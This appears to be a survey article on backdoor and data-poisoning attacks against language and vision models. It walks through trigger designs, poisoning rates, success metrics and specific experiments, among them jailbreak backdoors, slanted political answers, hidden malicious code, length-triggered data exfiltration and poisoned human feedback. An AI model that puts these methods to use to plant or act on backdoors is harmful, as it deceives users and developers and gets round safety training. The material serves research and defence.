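# Backdoor attacks on language and vision models in the academic work of 2024

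## What a backdoor is and how its success is measured

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one of the first. They trained a detector for US traffic signs to classify a stop sign as a speed limit whenever a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, was at the bottom of the sign. The detector did so for 90.3% of the stop signs with the square. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked only that figure would have had little reason to reject it. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign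 with 95% confidence.

The name comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows a password. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) draw this comparison in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, with the trigger as the password. In a neural network, the backdoor is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so there is no separate code to find.

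Early work mostly concerned classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers later adapted many of the attacks and defences to large language models. These models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an attacker can aim for more than a wrong label, such as a slanted opinion, insecure code, gibberish or a refusal to answer. Developers also give many chat models further training, called safety training, to make them refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak backdoor has a trigger that makes such a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

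### Data poisoning and adversarial examples

Most backdoors studied so far are planted through the training data, which makes them a form of data poisoning, but ordinary data poisoning needs no trigger. In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe an older kind that makes the model worse overall, and another that makes it err on unaltered inputs the attacker chose beforehand. Overall damage is easy to notice. Gu and colleagues cite an attack in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misread one class 99% of the time, and they note that any validation set would have exposed it.

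To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters only the input to an honestly trained model until the model gets it wrong, usually by querying the model repeatedly to find a change that works. A backdoor attacker does not need this search because they chose the trigger before training. Chen and colleagues note that earlier researchers, who used adversarial examples, had to craft special eyeglasses for each person who wanted to fool a face recognition system. After poisoning the training data, Chen and colleagues could use glasses from a shop, and different people could wear the same pair.

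Researchers use these terms more loosely than this. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for changes to the data, while others include changes to the training procedure. Researchers have used "stealthiness" to mean either that poisoned samples are hard to spot or that the attacker needs few of them.

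### One model, two objectives

The standard formulation splits the training set in two. In the notation of Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark for backdoors in language models, the clean part holds pairs $(x_c, y_c)$ of a prompt and a proper response. The poisoned part holds pairs $(x_b, y_b)$ of a prompt with the trigger and the response that the attacker wants. Training then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

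$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c), y_c) + \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)\big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output on $x$, and each loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the output gets further from the target. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to the ordinary task.

An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$, but one who only adds samples to somebody else's dataset cannot, because the victim's procedure normally weights every example equally. With $N_c$ clean and $N_b$ poisoned samples, the average loss over the whole set is then proportional to the average clean loss plus $N_b/N_c$ times the average backdoor loss. So $\lambda = N_b/N_c$, and *Backdoor Learning* gives the same value for attacks of the BadNets type. With one poisoned sample for every 99 clean ones, $\lambda$ is about 0.01.

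Such a small weight can be enough because the two loss terms apply to different inputs. If ordinary inputs never contain the trigger, a single function can give the right answer on them and the attacker's answer on inputs that do contain it, so both losses can come close to zero. Gu and colleagues describe this as two networks side by side, one doing the task and one detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker cannot add a network to an architecture that the user has fixed, but training can find weights that make one network do both jobs. Gu and colleagues found a similar division in their traffic-sign detector, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the image contained the trigger.

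*Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) attributes the success of backdoor attacks on language models to surplus parameters and to the models' ability to memorise unusual training samples, such as those containing a trigger that rarely occurs elsewhere. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) gives a mathematical argument for why the ordinary task hardly suffers. Its bound on the model's excess error on clean data grows by a factor of $1/(1-k/n)$ when $k$ of $n$ samples are poisoned. For 250 poisoned samples in a million, the factor is 1.00025. This bound applies only to the clean task and does not by itself guarantee that the model learns the backdoor.

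*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (2024) describes a backdoor as multitask learning with two conflicting objectives, and some conflict remains in practice. As Gu and colleagues raised the share of poisoned images in a digit-reading task, errors on triggered images fell and errors on clean ones rose. Average accuracy can also understate the loss for particular classes. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the traffic-sign detector's average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

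### Where an attacker can get in

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and longest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web. Models that handle images often learn from image-text pairs instead. Fine-tuning is any later training on a smaller dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, most commonly instruction tuning, uses prompts paired with good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

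An attacker could tamper with the web pages used for pre-training, the instructions from contractors or crowdworkers used for fine-tuning, or the preference comparisons used to train the reward model. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that attacks frequently target fine-tuning. Yet in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), citing earlier work, consider tampering with the web practically feasible and say that the feasibility of reaching fine-tuning data is less well studied. Researchers therefore often attack a stage where there is less evidence that an attacker could reach the data than there is for pre-training.

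Other attackers control the weights. They train a backdoored model, or edit the weights of a clean one directly, and put it on a public repository. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a common scenario in which a practitioner downloads a public dataset or an open model and uses it to fine-tune a model for personal use. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, whereas a closed model is available only through its provider's service. This difference also affects defence, because someone who receives a poisoned dataset can clean it and someone who downloads a poisoned model can retrain it, but a customer who can only send queries cannot alter the model.

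Finally, an attacker may control only part of the prompt, such as the worked examples or the documents a system retrieves to answer a question. Liu et al. and Zhao et al. both list such methods among backdoor attacks. This stretches the term, since the attack leaves the model's weights unchanged and its effect lasts only while the tampered text is in the model's input.

### Triggers

The simplest text trigger is a rare word, typically a meaningless string of two letters. A whole sentence can also be a trigger, and an innocuous one will look less strange to a reader. Fendley and colleagues distinguish these fixed triggers from triggers that are a property of the text, such as its syntax or its style (the prose of the Bible, say). For a syntactic trigger, the attacker paraphrases each poisoned sample to fit a grammatical template. Someone who suspects a fixed string can search the dataset for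 it, but samples that share only a sentence form may have no unusual word in common.

A trigger can also be a topic or a date. If the trigger is any discussion of a certain company, ordinary users will set it off without knowing, and the attacker needs no access to their prompts. A date trigger may be a year written in the prompt or a mention of events that took place after the model's training data ended. The survey *Backdoor Learning* calls the equivalent in images semantic triggers. For example, a model can learn to misclassify cars with racing stripes, and nobody has to alter a picture to set off the backdoor.

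More often, the attacker alters the input. An image patch replaces a few pixels, as the yellow square did, while faint noise covers the whole image. Chen and colleagues mixed a pattern $k$ into a photograph $x$ by the formula $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where a small $\alpha$ makes the pattern hard to see. They found that the pattern's strength need not be the same in training and in use. With 115 poisoned photographs at $\alpha = 0.2$ in the training data, a random pattern succeeded 53.74% of the time when used at the same strength and 97.43% of the time at $\alpha = 0.5$. The attacker can therefore keep the pattern faint in the training data, where people might inspect it, and make it stronger when triggering the backdoor.

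Physical objects are less reliable triggers. Chen and colleagues photographed five people in real sunglasses from five angles. For two of them, the attack always worked with 40 poisoned samples, but for the other three it sometimes failed even with 200. Li and colleagues write in *Backdoor Learning* that attacks designed for digital images have failed in the physical world because a camera changes the trigger's position and appearance.

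With any of these triggers, a wrong label can also expose the attack. If a picture of a dog carries a faint pattern and the label "cat", an inspector may miss the pattern but notice the wrong label. Clean-label poisoning avoids this by using altered examples that still look correctly labelled to a human. The attacker adds the trigger to pictures of cats and leaves the label alone. This alone teaches the model little about the trigger, because it can recognise the cats without it. The survey *Backdoor Learning* describes the work of Turner and colleagues as the first of this kind. They slightly distorted the images before adding the trigger, to weaken the natural features and make the model rely more on the trigger. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a dog to have it classified as a cat. According to the survey, clean-label attacks usually work less well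 than those with false labels.

### Measures

| Measure | What it counts | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants | High |
| Untriggered rate | Share of inputs without the trigger on which the same unwanted behaviour appears | Low |
| Clean accuracy | Performance on the ordinary task, on inputs without the trigger | As good as an unpoisoned model's |
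| Near-trigger accuracy | Share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model stays harmless | High |
| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples, or tokens, as a share of all training data | Low |
| Poison count | Absolute number of poisoned samples | Low |

Papers use different labels for these measures, and one of them can mislead. Souly and colleagues use "clean accuracy" for the share of untriggered outputs that don't show the unwanted behaviour. This is 100% minus the untriggered rate defined above, and it doesn't measure how well the model still does its ordinary task. Their term "near-trigger accuracy" describes an older idea. In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested their face recognition models with the wrong glasses and the wrong patterns, and none of these activated the backdoor.

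Papers usually report attack success rate (ASR) first, but it can make an attack look more effective than it is. In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes two chat models on poisoned data and gives both the same 200 harmful requests. With the trigger, model A complies with 180 (an ASR of 90%) and model B with 140 (70%). Without the trigger, A complies with 120 (60%) and B with 4 (2%). The trigger therefore adds only 30 percentage points in A, compared with 68 in B, because A already complies with most harmful requests without it.

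Subtracting the untriggered rate may not be enough to isolate the backdoor's effect. Suppose that model A, before any poisoning, complied with 100 of the requests without the trigger's words and 110 with them. The wording alone then accounts for 5 points, which leaves 25 for the backdoor. The untriggered rate has also risen from 50% to 60%, so the fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals even without the trigger, which an ordinary safety test could detect. This kind of correction can't be made from the ASR alone, but it is possible with *BackdoorLLM*, where Li and colleagues report the rates with and without the trigger for both unpoisoned and poisoned models.

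The percentage of training data that is poisoned does not by itself establish how much work an attack takes or whether it is practical. Suppose an attacker has 250 poisoned samples. They make up 5% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000 examples, 0.05% of a set of 500,000, and 0.000025% of a pre-training collection of a billion documents, but the attacker's work is the same each time. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents similarly made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The percentage also depends on the unit, because a poisoned document four times as long as the average counts for about four times as much when measured by tokens as when measured by documents.

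For a backdoor that produces gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured the rise in perplexity (how improbable a text is) instead of the attack success rate (ASR). Persistence is how well a backdoor survives later training or a defence. A detector's false acceptance rate is the share of poisoned inputs or models that it lets through, and its false rejection rate is the share of clean ones that it flags.

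### Origins

Both founding papers date from 2017. *BadNets* assumed that the user had handed the whole training process to the attacker, and in some cases it poisoned 10% or more of the data. Chen and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the model or the other training data. Five poisoned samples among about 600,000 were enough to make the model recognise one person's photograph as somebody else, and about 50 were enough for a trigger pattern that anyone could wear. Attacks on text models followed. Dai and colleagues (2019) inserted a neutral sentence into training samples for a sentiment classifier, and Kurita and colleagues (2020) showed that backdoors in classifiers for sentiment, toxicity and spam could survive fine-tuning. By 2021 researchers were using syntax and style as triggers.

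### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have since studied backdoors in several settings, and the same ASR means something different in each. When they train or fine-tune an open model on data they poisoned themselves, they can vary one factor at a time and show that an attack works under known conditions. This does not establish whether an outsider could have got that data into a real training set. A test on a closed commercial model is closer to practice because the attack faces any screening the provider uses, but researchers cannot see the weights or the full training procedure, and the provider may change both.

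If the designers of a defence also choose the attacks used to test it, a good result shows that the defence can work, but gives little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works. Contests and common benchmarks leave that choice to the organisers, whose selection of models and triggers also limits what anyone can conclude. A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, provided that its assumptions hold. Li and colleagues report in *Backdoor Learning* that these assumptions usually do not hold, and that defences with a guarantee generally performed worse in practice than defences without one.

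## Experiments that poison instruction and code data

Few university researchers can afford to pre-train a large language model, but many can fine-tune one that a company has released. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each open model in three to nine hours on at most four graphics cards. With runs this short, a small group can plant the same backdoor many times, changing only the trigger, the number of poisoned examples or the model each time. Three of the studies below first appeared online in 2023 and were published in 2024 at NAACL, a conference on language processing.

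### How researchers build such an experiment

In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a chat model write negatively about Joe Biden and behave normally on everything else.

1. They chose a base model, Llama with 7 billion parameters, and a clean dataset, Alpaca, which pairs 52,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.
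2. They had ChatGPT write questions and tasks about Biden. The topic itself is the trigger.
3. They sent each question to text-davinci-003 with an extra request to make the sentiment towards Biden subtly more negative, and kept the answers.
4. They deleted the extra request, so that each poisoned sample was an ordinary question with a slanted answer, and swapped these samples for an equal number of clean ones.
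5. They fine-tuned the base model on the mixture with Alpaca's standard script, which goes through the data three times.
6. They gave the finished model 200 new questions about Biden, 200 on a comparable topic, and 218 general instructions.

They call the deleted request a virtual prompt, because the model is meant to answer as if every question about Biden still ended with it. They also trained a comparison model on questions about Biden with unslanted answers. This separates the effect of the slant from that of having more text about Biden in the training data.

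Step 5 adjusts every weight in the model. Many other researchers save memory with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They freeze each large weight matrix $W$ and train two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product (usually times a fixed factor) they add to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. A variant called QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each. Backdoors seem to fit easily into such a small change. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted the same backdoor in one model by several methods. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.88% when they trained all the weights and 100% with adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32.

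In all these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned samples into the training set themselves. Most assume that the attacker works as an annotator, contributes to a crowdsourced collection, or publishes a dataset that a developer then downloads, though in one study the attacker trains the whole model. None of the researchers tried to get poisoned data past a real developer, so their ASRs are for an attacker who already has write access to the fine-tuning data. Yan and colleagues describe getting that access as a significant obstacle.

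The experiments usually don't inspect the poisoned samples before training. When Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and dropped the low-rated ones, this removed most of the poisoned samples in most settings. The filtering stopped the attack on the topic of Biden but was less successful against a similar attack on abortion.

### A topic as the trigger

Fifty-two poisoned samples, 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%. Half as many raised it to 26%, and ten times as many raised it to only 44.5%. Yan and colleagues attribute this ceiling to the test questions, some of which leave little room for criticism, such as those asking which president Biden served under as vice-president or what he has achieved. When the added samples contained honest answers instead of slanted ones, the share was 0.5%.

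The ASR of 44.5% is about as high as this attack could go, though later experiments reached 90% and more. When the researchers gave text-davinci-003 the extra request openly, 44.0% of its answers were negative. With the same request, only 11.0% of the unpoisoned 7-billion-parameter model's answers were. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's answers therefore made the small model slant its text more often than an explicit instruction did.

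Some topics were harder to shift than others. With 520 poisoned samples, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for questions about OpenAI, but only from 10% to 32% for questions about abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect the pre-training data is the reason, since it contains decades of argument about abortion and relatively little about OpenAI. Careful users might have noticed a change, because GPT-4's average rating of the answers about Biden fell from 7.3 to 5.3 out of 10. On general instructions the rating only fell from 5.1 to 5.0, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong.

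The same method worked less well for inserting code. The trigger was any request for a Python program, and the target was a harmless extra line that prints a fixed message. After training with 520 poisoned samples, the line appeared in 39.6% of the answers to 164 Python problems and in 3.0% of the answers to Java problems. The attack had no effect until about 0.5% of the training data was poisoned, ten times the smallest rate that worked in the Biden experiment. Yan and colleagues suggest that the pattern was hard to learn because the line had no fixed place in the program and nothing to do with the task.

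### Instructions and scattered words as triggers

A topic trigger affects ordinary users, but an attacker who plans to send the triggered input themselves can choose a rarer trigger. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) used the task instruction, the sentence that tells the model what to do with a text, as the trigger. They replaced the instruction in a small share of the training examples, as little as 1%, and left the texts and labels unchanged. They chose only examples that already had the label the attacker wanted, which makes this clean-label poisoning. To get a plausible replacement, they showed ChatGPT six examples with the labels flipped and asked what instruction would lead to those labels.

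They tested this on FLAN-T5, a family of open models from Google, with four classification datasets covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. The ASR averaged 95.36%. Triggers in the text itself did much worse under the same conditions. The best of the five methods tried searches for words that correlate with the target label, and it averaged 45.97%. Rare words averaged 17.07%. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On film reviews it was 95.57%, compared with 95.61% for an unpoisoned model.

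The gap calls for caution, partly because the main comparison gives no ASR for an unpoisoned model that receives the same rewritten instructions. ChatGPT wrote those instructions to make flipped labels plausible, so an unpoisoned model might give some of the same answers just by following them. This can't be the whole explanation, since replacing the instruction with an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD still gave an average ASR of 80.43%.

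Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models again on one of the other datasets, as a user might after downloading one. They report no significant decrease in ASR, but the ASR of the film-review backdoor fell from 99.31% to 97.77% after training on tweets and to 78.90% after training on hate speech. The starting model made a larger difference. In LLaMA2 with 70 billion parameters, the film-review backdoor had an ASR of 96.5% in the base version and 76.3% in the chat version, which had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. For hate speech, the figures were 83.3% and 45.6%.

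Part of a rewritten instruction can also trigger the backdoor. In tests on two of the datasets, a tenth of the instruction was enough to produce a high attack success rate. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden would prefer a trigger that works only when it is complete.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, built a trigger from two common words, one in the instruction and one in the text it applies to. If each word appears in its place in 1 of every 100 ordinary prompts, independently of the other, both appear in 1 of every 10,000, so users will rarely set off the backdoor by accident.

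But if every poisoned sample contains both words, each word alone predicts the attacker's answer as well as the pair does, and the model may react to either. Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative samples", which contain only part of the trigger and keep the correct answer. A trigger of $n$ words has $2^n - 2$ incomplete versions (all combinations except none and all), so a two-word trigger has two. Even with these samples, the model still reacted when both words were in the same part of the prompt, although it had never seen them together there. The researchers then added three more kinds of negative sample, with both words in the instruction, both in the text, or the two swapped.

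In one experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained on 16,000 short messages, each labelled with one of six emotions. When 3% of the training data had the full trigger and the attacker's label, the attack success rate was 100%. Incomplete or misplaced triggers produced the attacker's label at most 2.06% of the time, compared with 2.17% to 2.97% for an unpoisoned model on the same inputs.

The 3% covers only the attack's 480 positive samples. The attack also uses 480 of each of five kinds of negative sample, which adds another 2,400. Altogether, the altered examples made up about 15% of the enlarged training set. When the negative samples were cut by half in a test on another model, GPT-J-6B, the word in the instruction alone was enough to set off the backdoor 35.11% of the time. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model and gives it away, and who can therefore add as many samples as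 they like. For someone who has to smuggle samples into another developer's dataset, adding 2,880 would be much harder than adding 52.

### Input length as a trigger

Wen and colleagues showed in 2026 that the length of an input can trigger a backdoor, whatever words it contains. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, compares all tokens with one another at once, so its designers must encode each token's position to preserve word order. These encodings also give the model information about the input's length, which a backdoor can respond to. The researchers tried three versions, in which the backdoor activates above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length.

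The poisoned samples were texts that naturally had the right length, either found or written for the purpose, and each was given a false label. None were padded, because the model might have learned to recognise the filler. On four recent open models (Gemma-3, Qwen-3, Phi-4 and Olmo-3, in versions of roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters), every version of the trigger reached an attack success rate (ASR) above 96%. Ninety poisoned samples were enough for an average ASR of 91.43%, with a spread of 8.49 points, and poisoning about 5% of the training data brought it close to 100%. The task was to sort news articles by topic, and an unpoisoned model already chooses the target topic 25% of the time, so the 90 samples added about 66 points.

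To test whether the model was responding to length rather than to something else that long articles have in common, the researchers took articles of 30 to 60 tokens, far below the threshold of 90, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. When they added the same constant to every position, the model chose the target topic 24.2% of the time, its normal rate. When they doubled the distances between positions, so that the same words seemed to be spread over a longer text, the rate rose to 81.7%, and when they tripled the distances, it rose to 100%. Adding blank tokens that the model was set to ignore had no effect. These results are unusually direct evidence of what a backdoor responds to.

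Lengths one token away from the target partly activate the backdoor, and training the model to ignore those lengths lowers the peak ASR. Ordinary long texts with correct labels also weaken the backdoor, and a real dataset would contain some. With 100 of them in the training data, the ASR fell to 78.12% when the trigger was an exact length but only to 94.90% when it was a length threshold.

A length threshold is also useful to an attacker because a long conversation will eventually cross it without anybody doing anything unusual. Wen and colleagues demonstrated a model that begins sending the conversation to an outside address once the threshold is crossed, though they present this as a proof of concept and not as a reliable way of stealing data. They also made a backdoor that requires both length and a rare word, which extends the idea of Huang and colleagues to a trigger that is only partly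 visible in the text.

### Backdoors in code models

Programmers may run what a code assistant writes without reading all of it. In *Double Backdoored*, Hossen, Chilukoti and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open code models with QLoRA on about 16,400 Python tasks. In the poisoned samples, a harmless-looking sentence asking for tidy code followed the task. The answer contained a few lines of malicious code but still solved the task, so a programmer who only checked that the program worked would have accepted it.

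For each of 164 test problems the researchers had the model write $n = 10$ answers, and GPT-3.5 judged which of them were malicious. If $t$ answers are malicious, the chance that a random choice of $k$ answers includes at least one of them is

$$1 - \binom{n-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They average this over all the problems. With $k = 1$ it reduces to $t/n$, so their main figure is the average share of malicious answers.

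Poisoning 81 samples, or 0.5% of the data, produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 86.3% in CodeLlama 7B, 81.7% in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 76.9% in StarCoder2 7B. Without the trigger sentence, the rates were between 0.5% and 0.8%. With 3% of the data poisoned, the ASR was nearly 100% in all three models. The models still solved most of the problems they had solved before. StarCoder2 had the largest drop, from 44.1% of problems solved to 40.3%.

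These models could already write malicious code and did not reliably refuse to, which probably helped the attack. When asked openly for such code, the unpoisoned versions complied in 56.9% to 81.2% of cases, so the backdoor only had to connect an existing ability to a new cue.

Hossen and colleagues also made the pattern easy to learn by always putting the malicious lines at the end of the answer, between two fixed markers. When they disguised the lines and worked them into the program, the ASR fell to 44.3% in CodeLlama and 57.6% in DeepSeek-Coder but stayed at 76.4% in StarCoder2. Because the malicious code in both versions had nothing to do with the task, they had GPT-3.5 discard training examples whose answers did not match their instructions. The ASR then dropped to 1.6% or less, even with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned. They warn that an attacker could write code that fits the task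 better and is harder to filter out.

They also tried requests about managing an operating system as a topic trigger. With 162 poisoned samples, it succeeded 75.5% to 86.7% of the time, compared with about 1% on other requests. The Python trigger of Yan and colleagues succeeded less often in their tests, at 70.2% in CodeLlama and under 6% in the other two models.

The attack success rates (ASRs) in these experiments have different baselines, so the last column of the table gives the closest available figure for how often the same output appears without the backdoor or without the trigger.

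| Experiment | Trigger | Model and task | Poison count | ASR | Rate for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A topic (Biden) | Alpaca 7B, general instructions | 52 | 40% | 0% (unpoisoned model) |
| Xu and colleagues | A rewritten instruction | FLAN-T5, four classification tasks | From 1% of the data | 95.4% on average | Not in the main comparison |
| Huang and colleagues | Two words in set places | LLaMA-7B, emotions | 480, plus 2,400 negative samples | 100% | 16.5% (unpoisoned model, same inputs) |
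| Hossen and colleagues | A sentence | Three code models, Python tasks | 81 | 76.9% to 86.3% | 0.5% to 0.8% (no trigger) |
| Wen and colleagues | Input length | Open model, news topics | 90 | 91.4% | 25% (unpoisoned model) |

Souly and colleagues later found that in pre-training the poison count matters more than the rate.

### Whether larger models learn backdoors faster

Larger models generally learn more from each example, and they might also learn faster from poisoned ones. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) contains early evidence for this. With 100 poisoned samples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in a second experiment in the same paper, which tried to degrade the model's answers in general, the largest model was less affected than the two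 smaller ones. The paper also tested only three sizes from a single model family, which is too few for a statistical test.

Bowen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each model for five passes over 5,000 examples, at most 100 (2%) of which were poisoned. Of the three poisoned datasets, one taught the model to comply with harmful requests, one taught it to give slanted answers about Biden, and one taught it to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025. Only the last dataset has a trigger that the attacker can add to a prompt or leave out.

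A language model scored the answers for how much of the unwanted behaviour they showed, and the researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression of the form

$$\text{learned score} = \beta \log N + a_{\text{family}} + c_{\text{rate}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The other two terms are constants for each model family and each poisoning rate, so that $\beta$ reflects differences of size within a family. A positive $\beta$ means that larger models picked up more of the behaviour.

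After five passes through the data, $\beta$ was 0.063 for harmful requests ($p = 0.001$), 0.040 for slanted answers ($p = 0.022$) and 0.024 for the year trigger ($p = 0.129$). The $p$-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if size made no difference, and the conventional threshold is 0.05. If the logarithm is natural, a tenfold increase in size corresponds to a rise of about 0.15 in the harmful-request score, which runs from 0 to 1, and about 0.06 in the year-trigger score. The effect of size is clear for harmful requests, where the poisoned data weakens safety training. For the year trigger, the only real backdoor of the three, the estimate is also positive but could be due to chance, and Bowen and colleagues call that evidence inconclusive but suggestive.

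In one family, Google's Gemma-2, the larger versions learned less of the unwanted behaviour, contrary to the trend. Without Gemma-2, the effect of size is significant for all three datasets after five passes. But the researchers excluded it after seeing its results, and for the year trigger they estimated only a 0.637 probability that its trend is really reversed, which is a weak reason to exclude it. They also suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 may instead be unusually easy to poison and the larger ones normal.

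The other experiments don't settle whether larger models are easier to poison. Huang and colleagues conclude that they are harder to attack, because LLaMA-7B needed 3% of positive samples for a stable result, while the 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions needed 5% and 10%. But their figures vary irregularly. At 1%, the ASR was 28.10% for the smallest model and 70.00% for the middle one, and for the largest it fell from 96.53% to 50.27% when the share rose from 3% to 5%. Xu and colleagues found the two largest FLAN-T5 models typically easier to poison than the three smaller ones. Yan and colleagues saw little difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters when the attack aimed to slant answers, but less success with the larger model when it aimed to insert code.

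Hossen and colleagues found no consistent pattern with size in their code models. Wen and colleagues tested Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, but the attack success rate was close to 100% for all of them, so the tests could not show whether size made a difference. Being larger clearly doesn't protect a model, but it remains uncertain whether it makes a triggered backdoor easier to plant. The answer may depend on the model family and on what the backdoor does.

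### How backdoored models explain their answers

Users can ask a language model to explain its answer, and the explanation might reveal a backdoor. In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in LLaMA 3-8B with a word, a sentence or a grammatical pattern as the trigger. In most cases the trigger made the model mislabel film reviews or tweets, with ASRs from 95% to 100%. To get an explanation, the researchers gave the model the review and the start of a sentence saying that it was positive or negative "because", and the model completed the sentence. They did this five times for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs.

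GPT-4o rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For film reviews with a single word as the trigger, average relevance fell from 4.48 on clean inputs to 2.01 on triggered ones, and average clarity fell from 4.07 to 2.16. Scores fell similarly with the other triggers and datasets. The five explanations for one triggered review also resembled each other less than the five for a clean review. In about 17% of the triggered cases, the explanation cited the trigger as the reason, for example by describing a meaningless symbol as a positive word. The other explanations usually didn't mention the trigger, so a user who asked only once would probably get a poor argument with no sign of what caused it.

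Some of this difference may arise because the model has to explain a wrong label on triggered inputs. A model without a backdoor might also give weak and inconsistent reasons if it had to argue that a bleak review was positive, so a poor explanation could be a sign of an ordinary mistake.

Ge and colleagues also read off a provisional prediction at each layer of the model. The eventual label was prominent well before the last layer for clean reviews, but for triggered reviews it emerged only in the final few layers and with lower confidence. When explaining a triggered answer, the model also put more attention on the words it had just produced and less on the review.

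## Experiments that poison human feedback

In the previous experiments, the attackers wrote the answers that the model learned to copy. An annotator giving human feedback has less control because they only choose between answers written by a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices in two steps, and a backdoor has to survive both.

### From annotators' choices to a chat model

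In the first step, developers train a reward model, typically a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. This number is the reward $r(x,y)$ for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The annotators' comparisons contain no numbers, only a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. To connect the two, developers assume that an annotator prefers $y^+$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

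Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all comparisons, which pushes the rewards of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

In the second step, the language model writes its own answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then adjusts the language model to maximise

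$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that difference.

A dishonest annotator can act only before the reward model is trained. In the data collection that Anthropic described in 2022, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers, so an attacker could add a trigger to a harmful request and then prefer the more harmful answer. The reward model may learn to score harmful answers above harmless ones when the prompt contains the trigger. However, the attacker neither writes nor labels any answers when the language model is then trained with that reward model. The backdoor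 reaches the language model only if that model receives prompts with the trigger, produces harmful answers to some of them, and earns enough reward to change its behaviour. If it nearly always refuses, even a badly corrupted reward model has few harmful answers to reward.

### Rando and Tramèr's attack

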